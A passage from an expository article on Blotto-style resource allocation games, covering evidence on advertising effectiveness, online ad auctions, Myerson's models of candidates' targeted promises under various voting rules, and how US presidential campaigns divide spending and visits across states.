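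No other pair of fixed allocations is stable either. An even split limits the smaller firm to 0.5. Any uneven split leaves one region with less than 3 units, and the smaller firm could win more than 0.5 by concentrating there. The larger firm would then do better by returning to the even split, and the cycle would start again. As in Borel's game, a stable outcome requires mixed strategies.

The limit on r can be much lower when players care about how many battlefields they win. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, studied two players who divide one overall prize according to the number of battlefields each has won. The players have no fixed budgets but pay for their effort. A fixed-allocation equilibrium exists, whatever the players' costs and the exact prize rule, if r is at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of battlefields. This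 limit is 0.5 for three battlefields and 0.2 for nine. Above it, no such equilibrium exists under majority rule if one player's costs are far enough above the other's. This game fits a firm that needs to lead in most regions, perhaps to win a national contract, better than Friedman's does.

### How much television advertising changes sales

The lottery rule implies that advertising has a large effect. If a brand with a fifth of the market spends 1% more and its rivals spend the same as before, its sales should rise by about 0.8%. In the power version, the predicted rise is r(1 − s)%, where s is the brand's market share.

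The measured effect is far smaller. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 established US brands of packaged goods, using weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014. Companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales with advertising would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore adjusted for each store's usual sales, the season and national changes from month to month.

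Their method relies on the fact that companies buy as much as 80% of television advertising time well in advance, often in bulk, so the advertising that airs in a given area and week depends partly on which slots happen to be available. As a check, the researchers compared stores in neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between television markets and found nearly the same results.

For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014% in the long run. The mean was 0.023%, and for two thirds of the brands the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustments, the median estimate would have been about twice as high. Shapiro and colleagues compare their results with 1980s experiments that randomly assigned households to different television advertising. Those experiments covered 141 brands and found an average effect of 0.05% for established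 products, still far below the lottery rule's prediction.

For a brand with a fifth of the market, the 2021 median corresponds to a power of about 0.02. At that power, a firm that doubled its spending against an equal rival would raise its share from 50% to only 50.3%. These brands also advertise outside television, but that could explain the gap on its own only if television made up less than a fiftieth of their advertising spending. At such a low power, Friedman's prediction that market shares match shares of spending fails. His advice to spend in proportion to value still holds, though a firm that ignored it would lose little. The study covered only established products, and new ones may respond more strongly to advertising.

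Dividing a budget among regions, as Friedman analysed, is also a small part of what these brands do. The median brand spent 3.7% of its television budget on spots it bought locally. Most of the money went to cable and network advertising, which brands buy nationally.

Most of the advertising also lost money. Assuming a profit margin of 30%, Shapiro and colleagues estimated that a dollar of advertising in a given week brought the median brand 12 cents in profit. They estimated that about a third of the brands profited from their whole advertising schedule compared with not advertising, but for more than half of the brands the estimates were too uncertain to tell a gain from a loss.

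Rivalry alone doesn't explain these losses. Competing firms may well spend so much that their efforts cancel out, but a firm that can keep unspent money should still stop when another dollar of advertising wouldn't pay for itself, given what its rivals spend. Shapiro and colleagues held rivals' advertising constant and found that most brands had spent past that point. Managers who must use up a fixed budget would also overspend, as would players in Borel's game, who gain nothing from unspent money. The researchers suggest other explanations, including the risk to managers' careers if they admit that advertising failed, and a mistaken belief that it usually works.

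Firms may also fail to learn from results. In a study of search advertising, Rao and Simonov found no correlation between how well a firm's advertisements worked and whether it kept advertising. This is a problem for any model in which firms reach an equilibrium by adjusting to what is profitable.

### Repeat purchases, loyalty and market growth

The assumption that a consumer buys only one of several substitutes fits some products better than others. Someone who buys a car usually leaves the market for years, but someone who buys toothpaste will need more within months and may choose another brand. Treating each purchase as a separate battlefield only partly solves this problem, because one advertisement can influence several purchases, so a firm cannot assign its money to one purchase at a time. In their main estimates, Shapiro and colleagues assumed that advertising loses a tenth of its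 remaining effect each week, which leaves about half after six or seven weeks.

A game can have a simple equilibrium even when spending on one battlefield affects the outcome on another. *The I Days of Christmas* models two firms that divide their advertising budgets over the days of a pre-Christmas campaign. Sales are heaviest at the end, but early advertising can affect later sales. In the equilibrium, both firms divide their budgets over the days in the same proportions, as firms do over regions in Friedman's and Uchiyama's models.

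Loyal customers give a firm an advantage before anyone spends anything. Paarporn and Marden model this advantage under the highest-bid rule as a head start that a rival must overcome to win the battlefield. They also consider a firm that builds its own head start by committing money in advance, where its rival can see it. In the General Lotto version, two firms with equal budgets normally win half the value each. Paarporn and Marden's formulas imply that a firm that commits half its budget in advance wins only 46%, because its rival can avoid the places where the firm is strong, and that a firm that commits everything wins nothing. But the model covers a single contest, whereas loyalty can benefit a firm for many years, for example by giving it a [lasting lead in one region](#).

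Advertising can also enlarge the market, in which case the game is not constant-sum. An advertisement for one brand of cold medicine might remind people to buy another. When Shapiro and colleagues measured how the leading competitor's advertising affected a brand's sales, the estimates centred on zero. About 10% were significantly positive, about 10% significantly negative and the rest indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against the constant-sum assumption, because if a brand's advertising barely changes its own sales, the amount it takes from any one rival would usually be too small to detect. Earlier studies they cite found effects in both directions, even among prescription drugs.

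### Auctions for online advertising

An online advertising slot is more like a prize in Borel's game than the sale that may follow is. Each time a page loads, the slot shows one advertisement. Websites commonly auction the slot, and the highest bidder gets all of it, although some auctions also consider the advertisement's quality. A sale is much less certain, because the viewer may ignore the advertisement, or see a rival's an hour later and buy that product instead.

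A player in a Blotto game loses whatever they commit to a battlefield, even if someone else wins it, whereas the losers of a typical advertising auction pay nothing and can bid the same money on the next slot. A limited budget still links the auctions, since each win leaves less money for the others, but the mixed strategies that solve Borel's game do not carry over directly.

Zia and Rao (2019), in *Search Advertising*, modelled advertisers with limited budgets who buy slots on two search platforms. When the platforms set low reserve prices (the minimum they will accept), two identical advertisers divide their budgets differently. Each favours a different platform, spending more there than that platform's share of users would justify. Each wants to appear on both platforms to get more clicks, but also wants the bigger budget on one of them to make its clicks there cheaper. One likely reason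 they become cheaper is that a rival with less money there runs out sooner and stops pushing up the price.

Higher reserve prices reduce the benefit of specialising. Zia and Rao found that, at the reserve prices that earn the platforms the most, advertisers divide their budgets in proportion to each platform's share of users, and the platforms take all the money. This is the same allocation as Friedman's, but it comes from price floors in an auction, so proportional spending alone does not show that the lottery rule applies.

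Platforms can also choose the rule by which advertisers win slots. Feige and colleagues studied websites that each announce a rule to advertisers with equal budgets. If every site divides its slots in proportion to spending, each site's revenue is proportional to its number of slots. But a large site may earn more by serving only advertisers who spend their whole budget with it.

In one example, 800 advertisers with $1 each compete for 800 slots, of which a small site has 80 and a large site has the rest. If the small site divides its slots in proportion to what each advertiser spends there, it is sure to earn more than $79, whatever the large site does. The result changes if the slots are split among 100 separate markets, one for each type of viewer, with eight advertisers and eight slots in each. The small site then has the equivalent of only 0.8 of a slot per market. If all eight advertisers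 deal exclusively with the large site, each gets 0.9 of a slot. An advertiser who left for the small site would get at most 0.8, so none leaves and the small site earns nothing.

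## Candidates' promises to voters

Candidates can court voters by promising benefits to particular people. In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, Myerson (1993) treated each voter as a battlefield. Every candidate has the same total to promise, an average of 1 unit per voter, and decides how unequally to divide it. No promise can be negative. Voters differ only in what they are promised, and each ranks the candidates by the size of their promises to that voter. The voting rule turns these rankings into points, and the candidate with the most points wins.

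A fixed budget is easier to justify for campaign promises than for advertising. Candidates promise the government's money, and only the winner has to deliver, so no candidate saves anything by promising less.

Myerson also assumed that each candidate chooses a probability distribution of offers and independently draws each voter's offer from it. This makes the contest a General Lotto game, though in a large electorate the average offer will still be very close to 1.

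### Equilibrium under plurality voting

Under plurality voting, each voter gives one point to one candidate, so the highest offer wins the vote. A contest among K candidates is then the many-player game described earlier, with an average bid of 1 on every battlefield. In equilibrium, a candidate's chance of winning a vote is again proportional to the offer. An offer of x, up to K, wins with probability x/K.

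The share of voters to whom a candidate offers at most x is

F(x) = (x/K)^(1/(K−1)).

The formula gives these figures for each candidate's promises:

| Candidates | Highest offer | Median offer | Share of the money promised to the most favoured fifth of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 89% |

As the number of candidates grows, each concentrates its promises on fewer voters, because plurality voting gives a candidate nothing for being a voter's second choice. With ten candidates, a median offer beats any one rival's offer half the time but beats all nine only once in 512 times. A candidate also needs only a tenth of the votes to stay level with nine equal rivals, so it can lose most voters and promise nearly everything to a minority.

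A candidate who promised every voter exactly 1 unit would do just as well against rivals who play this equilibrium. But if all the candidates did this, one of them could offer nothing to a few voters, use the savings to offer everyone else slightly more, and win nearly every vote.

### Other voting rules

Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, compares voting rules by the points a ballot gives each place in a voter's ranking, with 1 for first place and 0 for last. With four candidates, a plurality ballot gives 1, 0, 0, 0. A Borda ballot gives 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, so the points fall in equal steps. Under negative voting, each voter votes against one candidate, which amounts to 1, 1, 1, 0. Approval voting has no fixed list of points, since voters may give a point to as many candidates as they like.

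The political scientist Gary Cox found a way to measure how strongly each voting rule encourages candidates to serve minorities. Suppose a fraction Q of voters prefer a policy called Left and the rest prefer Right. Cox's threshold is the largest value of Q at which every candidate can support Right in equilibrium, leaving the Left voters unrepresented.

If one candidate switches to Left, that candidate gets 1 point from each Left voter and none from anyone else, or Q points per voter on average. The average over all the candidates is the average number of points that a ballot gives each candidate. If Q is smaller than that, the candidate who switched loses. Cox's threshold therefore equals this average: 1/K under plurality voting, 1/2 under Borda voting and (K − 1)/K under negative voting. Cox showed that the threshold is also 1/2 under approval voting.

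Myerson argues that a threshold of 1/2 is ideal for choosing a single winner. With a lower threshold, a candidate who supports a minority's policy may win. With a higher one, all the candidates may ignore a majority. For example, suppose 70% of voters prefer Left, but all four candidates support Right and each voter can only vote against one candidate. A candidate who switched to Left would lose, because the 30% who prefer Right would vote against them, while the other 70% would split their votes among the other three candidates, giving each about 23%.

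Cox's threshold also determines how unequal promises can be. Under any rule with a fixed list of points, as under plurality voting, expected points must rise in proportion to the offer, and the average offer of 1 must earn the average number of points. The highest offer is therefore 1 divided by the threshold. With ten candidates, the highest offer is 10 under plurality voting, 2 under Borda voting and 1.11 under negative voting.

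Under Borda voting, a candidate's points from a voter equal the proportion of rivals who offer that voter less. Candidates therefore spread their offers evenly between 0 and 2, however many candidates there are. Under negative voting, a candidate loses points only by coming last with a voter. With ten candidates, most offers are close to 1.11, and each candidate offers less than half the average to only about 6% of voters.

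Narrow promises can also crowd out useful public spending. In an example from Myerson, the winner can either hand out an average of 1 euro per voter or spend the money on a public good worth B euros to each. Suppose every candidate promises the public good. One of them could instead promise slightly more than B euros each to just under 1/B of the voters and nothing to the rest. That candidate would come first with the chosen voters and last with the others, averaging about 1/B points per voter. If 1/B is greater than Cox's threshold, the candidate wins.

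All the candidates can therefore promise the public good in equilibrium only if B is greater than 1 divided by the threshold. With five candidates, the public good must be worth more than five times its cost under plurality voting, twice its cost under Borda or approval voting, and 1.25 times its cost under negative voting.

### One ballot and one office

In a presidential election by plurality voting, each voter gives a whole vote to one candidate, and one candidate wins the whole office. In Myerson's model, only the first of these rules affects the candidates' promises. Giertz notes in *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation* that Myerson found candidates make the same promises under plurality voting as under proportional representation with party lists, where each voter still chooses one party but the parties divide the seats. Borda voting for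 a president also fills a single office, but it leads to more equal promises than plurality voting whenever there are more than two candidates.

When parties compete for a single office, only the winner's promises take effect. If several parties instead share power, and each delivers on its promises in proportion to its seats, every voter receives the average of several independent offers, so someone whom one party ignored may do well from another. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. With two equal parties, sharing power lowers it from 0.33 to 0.23. Giertz compared the income distributions that would follow an election and found more inequality under plurality voting for any given number of parties.

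Myerson points out that narrow appeals do less harm when an election fills many seats, because different winners can represent different minorities. However, in the 1993 model, the rules that can guarantee minorities a seat also produce the most unequal promises.

### How unequal two-party promises become

Plurality, Borda and negative voting are the same when there are only two candidates, since a ballot has only a first and a last place. In that case, Myerson's candidates spread their offers evenly between 0 and twice the average. *Distributive politics* (Laslier and Picard, 2000) examines the case where the number of voters is limited and the promises must add up exactly to the budget.

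One of Laslier and Picard's solutions extends Gross and Wagner's dome. The party assigns each voter one side of a regular polygon, picks a random point on a sphere resting over it, and drops the point straight down onto the polygon. Each voter's offer is the distance from that point to the voter's side. The distances always add to the same total, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and twice the average. Other solutions exist, but Laslier and Picard prove that none gives a voter more than twice the average.

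In the polygon solution, the poorest half of voters receive 25% of the money on average, the poorest fifth 5.3% and the richest fifth 34.7%. The Gini coefficient is about 0.32 in a large electorate. With Myerson's independent offers, the corresponding figures are 25%, 4%, 36% and 0.33, so requiring an exact budget makes little difference to overall inequality. Laslier and Picard consider the result fairly close to equality. But the voters in the model are identical, so all the inequality comes from electoral competition.

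### The number of serious candidates

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger observed that elections under plurality voting tend to have only two serious candidates, a pattern known as Duverger's law. Myerson explains it by noting that a vote matters only in a close race. A voter who likes a third candidate's offer best may think that candidate has no chance and choose between the leading two instead. As supporters leave, the third candidate's chances get worse, and more supporters leave.

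The same reasoning predicts M + 1 serious candidates when a district elects M legislators and each voter names only one person. Myerson cites evidence for this from Japan, whose districts had between one and six seats. Several trailing candidates can all remain serious if they are almost exactly tied, but voters begin to abandon any who falls slightly behind. Myerson argues this informally, without a proof.

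There are exceptions. *Voting as communicating* notes that minor parties won about 20% of the vote in the 1992 US presidential election, and that presidential primaries regularly have half a dozen or more candidates with substantial shares of the vote. A crowded primary is probably closer to Myerson's model than a general election is, at least until voters settle on the front-runners.

Duverger's law also weakens the assumption that the highest offer wins the vote. In another of Myerson's examples, an old corrupt party and a new honest one compete on each side of politics. Everyone would be better off if the honest parties replaced the corrupt ones. But if voters expect a close race between the two old parties, each voter does best by supporting the old party on their own side, and the honest parties get no votes.

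Proportional representation usually allows more parties to compete. Cox concluded that a district with M seats could have from two to M + 1 serious parties. Iaryczower and Mattozzi, in *On the Nature of Competition in Alternative Electoral Systems*, also predict more candidates in proportional elections. A realistic comparison may therefore be between two parties under plurality voting and several under proportional representation. Giertz found that the proportional system becomes slightly more unequal once it has more than five parties, even though the parties share power.

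### Loyal and uncertain voters

Many real voters already favour a party. Roberson's doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, analysed two parties whose supporters differ in loyalty. In equilibrium, each party tries to poach some of its rival's loyal voters with generous promises and offers the rest of them nothing. When the rival is stronger, a party ignores more of the rival's supporters and makes more unequal promises. A party is at a disadvantage among its rival's supporters, so it gives up on some of them to compete for others, much as Bob gave up on 40% of the battlefields when Alice had more money. Roberson found that the policies parties carry out are most unequal when both parties are strong and evenly matched.

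In Myerson's model, each voter supports whichever candidate offers them the most, so a slightly higher offer can win a vote outright. If candidates don't know how much a voter likes them for other reasons, a slightly higher offer only makes winning the vote a little more likely. *Distributive politics* (Osborne 2025) describes a model with this uncertainty, in which each extra unit of wealth also matters less to a voter than the one before. If the model has an equilibrium in which candidates don't randomize their promises, they all propose the same distribution, and in simple examples this gives swing voters more than other voters.

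*A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes the literature as split over whether candidates treat otherwise identical citizens unequally. The disagreement resembles the difference between the highest-bid and lottery rules. Myerson's prediction depends on how sharply voters respond to promises.

### When candidates choose their budgets

In *Targeted Campaign Competition, Loyal Voters, and Supermajorities*, Boyer, Konrad and Roberson (2017) studied candidates who win votes with messages aimed at individuals. Unlike Myerson's promises, these messages use up a candidate's resources whether the candidate wins or loses. If their budgets were fixed, two candidates would behave the same way whether they wanted a majority or the largest possible share of the vote, but when they choose their own budgets, the two aims lead to different equilibria.

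Suppose the prize, either the office or all of the votes, is worth 1 to each candidate. Two candidates who want as many votes as possible each spend 0.5 and split the vote evenly. Two who only want a majority each choose a total at random between 0 and 1, because a predictable total would let the rival win by spending slightly more. The candidate with the larger total wins. The winner's share of the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, so it should exceed 60% in four elections out of five.

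Boyer and colleagues offer this to explain large victories, but the model predicts too many of them, at least for US presidential elections. No candidate in the past two centuries has won much more than 61% of the popular vote. Spending can also be far more even than in the model. In 2012, Barack Obama spent $985.7 million and Mitt Romney $992.0 million, according to figures that Boyer and colleagues cite.

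Loyal voters may explain some of the difference, since they limit how many votes a campaign can change. They also give their candidate an advantage. Suppose 20% of voters are loyal to one candidate, but neither candidate knows who they are. The formulas in Boyer and colleagues imply that the other candidate spends nothing a quarter of the time and wins 37.5% of elections, although both spend the same on average.

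Candidates can also propose to tax or borrow more, so the government budget that pays for their promises need not be fixed, as it is in Myerson's model. Boyer and colleagues describe two models that allow this. In Ueda's model, candidates choose how much to take from the economy, and Myerson's conclusions do not carry over directly. In Lizzeri's, candidates always plan to borrow as much as they can, because this gives them more money to promise to particular voters.

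### Evidence on promises and targeted benefits

There is some evidence that voters respond to promises. For *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues collected promises from candidates for mayor in the Philippines and told randomly chosen voters about them. These voters were more likely to support the candidates whose promises were closest to their own preferences. Voters who also learned about past promises rewarded incumbents who had kept them. These results support a basic assumption of Myerson's model. However, the promises concerned policies, not sums of money for individuals, and the experiment did not compare voting rules.

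Brazil's legislative elections are proportional, but each voter names one candidate on a party's list, and the candidates with the most votes get the party's seats. Members of the same party therefore compete with one another. Myerson cites research by Barry Ames, who reported that candidates built narrow, separate bases of support and weakened their parties' common programmes. This fits Cox's threshold, which predicts narrow appeals when each voter can name only one of many candidates, but the case cannot separate the ballot's effect from that of other features of Brazilian politics. Myerson suggests that letting voters approve several candidates on the list would encourage broader appeals.

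Comparisons between countries must also account for geography, which Myerson's model leaves out. Many economists expect more targeted spending in countries that elect one legislator per district, because a party can win a majority of seats with half the votes in half the districts, or about a quarter of all votes. Plurality voting has no such advantage in Myerson's model, because all voters belong to a single electorate. Rickard (2012) studied government subsidies in fourteen developed countries, accounting for both the electoral system and how widely voters with a shared interest were spread. Subsidies measure targeted favours better than total welfare spending does, but a subsidy to an industry still reaches whole groups with a shared interest, whereas Myerson's candidates choose favourites among identical voters.

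*Electoral Systems, Partisan Politics, and Income Redistribution* (Górecki and Pierzgalski, 2023) compares New Zealand, which switched from plurality voting to proportional representation in the 1990s, with six countries that had majoritarian systems. The results largely support the view that proportional systems redistribute more because right-wing parties govern less often. Broad redistribution can reduce inequality between rich and poor even if parties also make narrow promises, so this finding neither confirms nor contradicts Myerson's prediction. A direct test would need data on what each candidate offered to similar voters, and on how those offers changed with the number of candidates or the form of the ballot.

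## Campaign spending across districts

A district is an undivided prize when the candidate who comes first wins all of it. In the United Kingdom and India, each constituency elects one member of the lower house by plurality voting. In American presidential elections, every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there (Gordon and Hartmann 2016, *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*). Maine and Nebraska give one vote to the winner of each congressional district and two to the statewide winner. Each state has between 3 and 54 electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. The Constitution does not require these rules, which each state sets by law.

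Parties divide money, staff and candidates' time among these districts. Time fits the Blotto game especially well, because candidates cannot add days before the election or save any for afterwards.

Sankoff and Mellos (1972), in *The Swing Ratio and Game Theory*, applied the plain game to parliamentary elections. Two parties with unequal resources compete for many equal seats, and whichever puts more into a seat wins it. Under the formula for unequal budgets, a party with 49 units against 51 expects to win 49/102 of the seats, or 48%, so being one point short of half the resources leaves it two points short of half the seats. Sankoff and Mellos treated a party's share of resources as its share of the vote, so they predicted that a party gaining 1% of the vote in a close election gains about 2% of the seats. Estimates from real elections ranged upward from about that figure. But the prediction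 concerns national totals, and a model could get those right while being wrong about where parties spend.

### The 3/2 rule

Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, concluded that presidential candidates should spend in each state roughly in proportion to its electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. If one state has four times the electoral votes of another, it should get about eight times the money.

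In *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto*, Valles and Beaglehole (2024) assume that the number of undecided voters in a state is proportional to its electoral votes, v. Each undecided voter decides independently by the lottery rule, and the candidate who wins more of them takes the state. Each candidate tries to maximize their expected number of electoral votes.

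Suppose the candidates spend equally, and one then spends slightly more, raising the chance of winning each undecided voter from 50% to 51%. With 100 undecided voters, the chance of winning the state rises to about 58%. With 400, it rises to about 66%, because chance variation matters less in a larger group. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore doubles the effect of campaigning on the chance of winning. The larger state is also worth four times as much, so the same effort adds eight times as much to the candidate's expected winnings.

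Each dollar does less as both candidates spend more. When each spends a in a state, an extra dollar there earns an amount proportional to

v × √v / a.

For this to be equal in every state, a must be proportional to v^(3/2).

Spending per electoral vote then rises with the square root of a state's electoral votes, so California, with 54, would get about four times as much per electoral vote as a state with 3. Small states have more electoral votes per resident, which offsets part of the difference. Brams and Davis found that voters in the largest states were up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest. Under a direct national vote, candidates in this model would spend in proportion to each state's number of voters.

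The rule protects a candidate only against small changes in a rival's plan. Suppose four equal states have 1,000 undecided voters each, and each candidate has 40 units to spend. Under the rule, both spend 10 units per state. If one candidate instead abandons a state and spends 13.3 units in each of the other three, each undecided voter in those three states backs that candidate with probability 57%. With 1,000 independent voters per state, that candidate is almost certain to win all three. The lottery rule for individual voters therefore produces something close to the highest-bid rule for states, and Bob's raid on Alice works again.

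Valles and Beaglehole looked for better strategies by having two simulated candidates play each other thousands of times. Both start by giving every allocation the same weight. After each round, they lower each allocation's weight according to how badly that allocation would have done against the rival's latest choice, then draw their next allocations at random in proportion to the weights. Over many rounds, average play approaches an equilibrium.

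When the researchers drew the states' values at random, average spending was closer to simple proportionality than to the 3/2 rule, even when the simulation began with a history of 5,000 rounds of 3/2 play. They report that spending was closer to the 3/2 rule for a set of very unequal states, but by the distances they printed, it was closer to proportionality in that case too.

### Tests on campaign records

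Brams and Davis found that their rule explained quite well how candidates divided their time in the four elections from 1960 to 1972. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, replied that much of this fit was a coincidence, because candidates go where the race is close and closeness was related to size. After adjusting for closeness, they still found some bias towards large states in 1960 and 1968, the two competitive elections of the four.

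Colantoni and colleagues attributed the remaining bias partly to states that candidates skip. A candidate whose ideal plan gives a small state only a few minutes will not go there, so the gap between large and small states looks larger than the candidate planned. Candidates also revise their plans during a campaign, and each revision may leave out the small states again. Colantoni and colleagues argued that the records fit a proportional rule that candidates apply repeatedly. When they compared the first five weeks with the last three, nearly all the estimated powers fell between 0.76 and 1.22, though they considered one assumption behind this comparison tenuous.

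The skipped states also make the power hard to estimate. The usual method takes logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers add a small amount to the zero for each unvisited state. For the 1972 Democratic ticket, the estimated power was 1.72 when they added 0.1 and 1.24 when they added 0.5. Because the estimate depends so heavily on this arbitrary choice, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a power of 3/2 from one much closer to 1.

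Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, had better records, from inside Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign. They covered four resources, and Bartels estimated a power for each:

| Resource | Estimated power | After adjusting for closeness and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign trips | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Television and radio advertising | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Money for state organisations | 1.20 | 0.99 |
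| State staff | 1.13 | 0.99 |

California had 15 times as many electoral votes as Wyoming, but Carter's campaign spent 160 times as much on advertising in California ($1.12 million against $7,000) while employing only 19 times as many staff. Bartels suggests that national headquarters bought advertising to win votes, whereas much of the money for state offices went to keep local supporters happy.

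Even advertising sometimes had a purpose other than winning over its audience. Bartels quotes the creative director of Gerald Ford's advertising, who said that the campaign had given up on black voters but bought a few spots on black radio so that the media could not report that it had given up on them. In a Blotto model, players use their whole budget to win battlefields, so the model should fit advertising and visits better than total spending.

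### Winning seats or winning a majority

The 3/2 rule assumes that candidates want as many electoral votes as possible, but a candidate with 270 becomes president and gains nothing from more. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compared parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of a majority, and found that the two goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Strömberg (2001), in *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation*, reports that Snyder also found that parties spend more in the leading party's safe districts than in the trailing party's.

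In an example with five seats, party A has an 80% chance of winning each of three, and party B has an 80% chance of winning each of the other two. If the results are independent, a seat in A's territory decides the majority when the other four split evenly, which happens 51% of the time. A seat in B's territory does so only 33% of the time. Raising the chance of winning one of A's seats by a percentage point therefore adds about one and a half times as much to either party's chance of a majority as doing the same in one of B's. A party trying only to win as many seats as possible would value them all equally. A usually gets its majority by holding its own three seats, so B has to take at least one of them to govern.

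Candidates who aim to win a majority may still favour large states. *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model* (Lake, 1979) assumes that candidates maximise their chance of winning the presidency. With equal budgets, they spend in proportion to each voter's Banzhaf power, which is the chance that one vote decides the state and the state decides the election, if everyone else votes at random. Bartels calculates that this is close to spending in proportion to electoral votes raised to the power 1.72, which matches Carter's trips and advertising before the adjustments. But random voting makes every state a toss-up, so the measure leaves out how close the race is in each state, which Colantoni and colleagues found important.

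In *Competition for a Majority*, Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2013) proved that a two-player Blotto game under the highest-bid rule, in which each player aims for a majority, has an equilibrium if ties are broken suitably, even when budgets and battlefields are unequal. If a different tie rule removes the equilibrium, each player can still get arbitrarily close to the chance of winning they would have had in that equilibrium.

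### States likely to decide the election

Strömberg dropped the assumption that voters make up their minds independently. His model treats a state's result as a forecast plus two random shifts, one national and one specific to the state. Events such as a scandal or a factory closure move many voters together, so their effects don't average out in a large electorate. Campaigning then has no more effect on the chance of winning a large state than on the chance of winning an equally close small one. This removes the square root from the 3/2 rule, and a state's value to a campaign becomes roughly proportional to its electoral votes.

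The closeness of a state's race matters much more than in the earlier models. Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a visit adds 0.4 points to that share. If the forecast is 50%, the visit raises the chance of winning the state from 50% to 54%. If it is 45%, the chance rises from about 11% to 13%, and if it is 40%, from 0.6% to 0.8%. Strömberg's forecasts, which use information from early September, missed by 3 points on average and were wrong about the winner in 14% of state contests.

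An evenly split state is unlikely to decide an election in which one party has a large national lead. If Republicans lead 60 to 40 nationally, for example, Democrats can win the presidency only after a national swing that would also put them well ahead in an evenly split state. The states most worth visiting are those with a forecast between the national one and an even split. With Strömberg's estimates, that means a Republican lead of about 55 to 45.

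Strömberg simulated a million results of the 2000 election to find these states. Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio were the most likely to decide the Electoral College and have a margin under two points. Each did so in 2.2% to 3.4% of the simulations.

The model's recommended visits had a correlation of 0.91 with the two tickets' actual visits, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. Almost any theory predicts more visits to large states, so visits per electoral vote are a harder test. That correlation was still 0.81 in 2000, but only 0.58 in 1992, 0.25 in 1988 and 0.12 in 1996. Strömberg points out that the 1988 and 1996 elections looked uneven beforehand, which makes it harder to tell which states matter and may give candidates other aims. The published version, *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008), reports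 a correlation of 0.9 for total visits in both 2000 and 2004.

A much simpler measure also works fairly well. In *Measuring the Strategic Value of States in the U.S. Electoral College*, Mihaley (2025) multiplied each state's share of electoral votes by how close its previous presidential election had been. The product predicted visits in 2016 and 2020 more consistently than Banzhaf power did.

### Why campaigns return to the same states

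*A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2021) notes that Republicans bought no television advertising in Texas in 2004 and Democrats bought none in California. Each party could leave its own stronghold undefended because its rival was too far behind to catch up. In Borel's game, neither party has any support before the spending starts, so both would usually compete for Texas and California, the most valuable battlefields, and neither could predict which states the other would neglect.

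Valles and Beaglehole added head starts to their simulation, with six equally valuable states and 30 units for each candidate. Both candidates spent more in the closer states, but the difference was visible only when some of the head starts were large. In lopsided states, the trailing candidate spent more than the leader. In this model, then, moderate differences in support are not enough to make spending as concentrated as it is in real campaigns.

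The 2024 presidential campaigns concentrated on seven states. Otis (2024), in *Presidential campaign events in 2024*, counted 261 public events by the two tickets between the party conventions and election day. The seven states hosted 94% of them, and 32 states had none. AdImpact's *Cycle in Review 2023-2024* (2024) puts presidential advertising from Joe Biden's withdrawal on 21 July to election day at $2.4 billion, of which $1.89 billion went to the same seven states.

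The table compares how the 3/2 rule and simple proportionality would divide the seven states' advertising money. The last column gives the Associated Press count of visits since March, from PBS's *Trump holds final campaign rally in Michigan before voting begins Tuesday* (2024).

| State | Electoral votes | Advertising ($ million) | Proportional rule | 3/2 rule | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
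| Pennsylvania | 19 | 513 | 387 | 446 | 80 |
| Georgia | 16 | 283 | 326 | 345 | 26 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 210 | 326 | 345 | 45 |
| Michigan | 15 | 358 | 306 | 313 | 63 |
| Arizona | 11 | 192 | 224 | 197 | 27 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 229 | 204 | 170 | 50 |
| Nevada | 6 | 110 | 122 | 79 | 25 |

Neither rule does better overall. The power that best fits the advertising figures is about 1.1, but seven states are too few to rule out 1.5. Neither rule explains the extra attention to Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which together had enough electoral votes to decide the election. Wisconsin, for example, had fewer electoral votes than Georgia but nearly twice as many visits.

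Comparing the same state across elections separates the effect of closeness from that of size more clearly, since a state's electoral votes hardly change. National Popular Vote, a group that campaigns to replace the current system, counts 73 campaign events in Ohio in 2012, 13 in 2020 and none in 2024. Michigan went from 1 event in 2012 to 45 in 2024. Ohio was still larger than Michigan in 2024, but it was no longer competitive.

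Spending can also be compared across congressional races, because every seat in a chamber counts the same. AdImpact reports that advertising in 2024 averaged $35 million in House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups and $20 million in those leaning to one party. If parties had spread the $1.7 billion total evenly over all 435 seats, each race would have received about $4 million. In the Senate races, sparsely populated Montana had 370,000 broadcast advertisements and Pennsylvania had 134,000, according to Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*. Airtime is cheaper in Montana, but a presidential candidate would have had little reason to buy any there.

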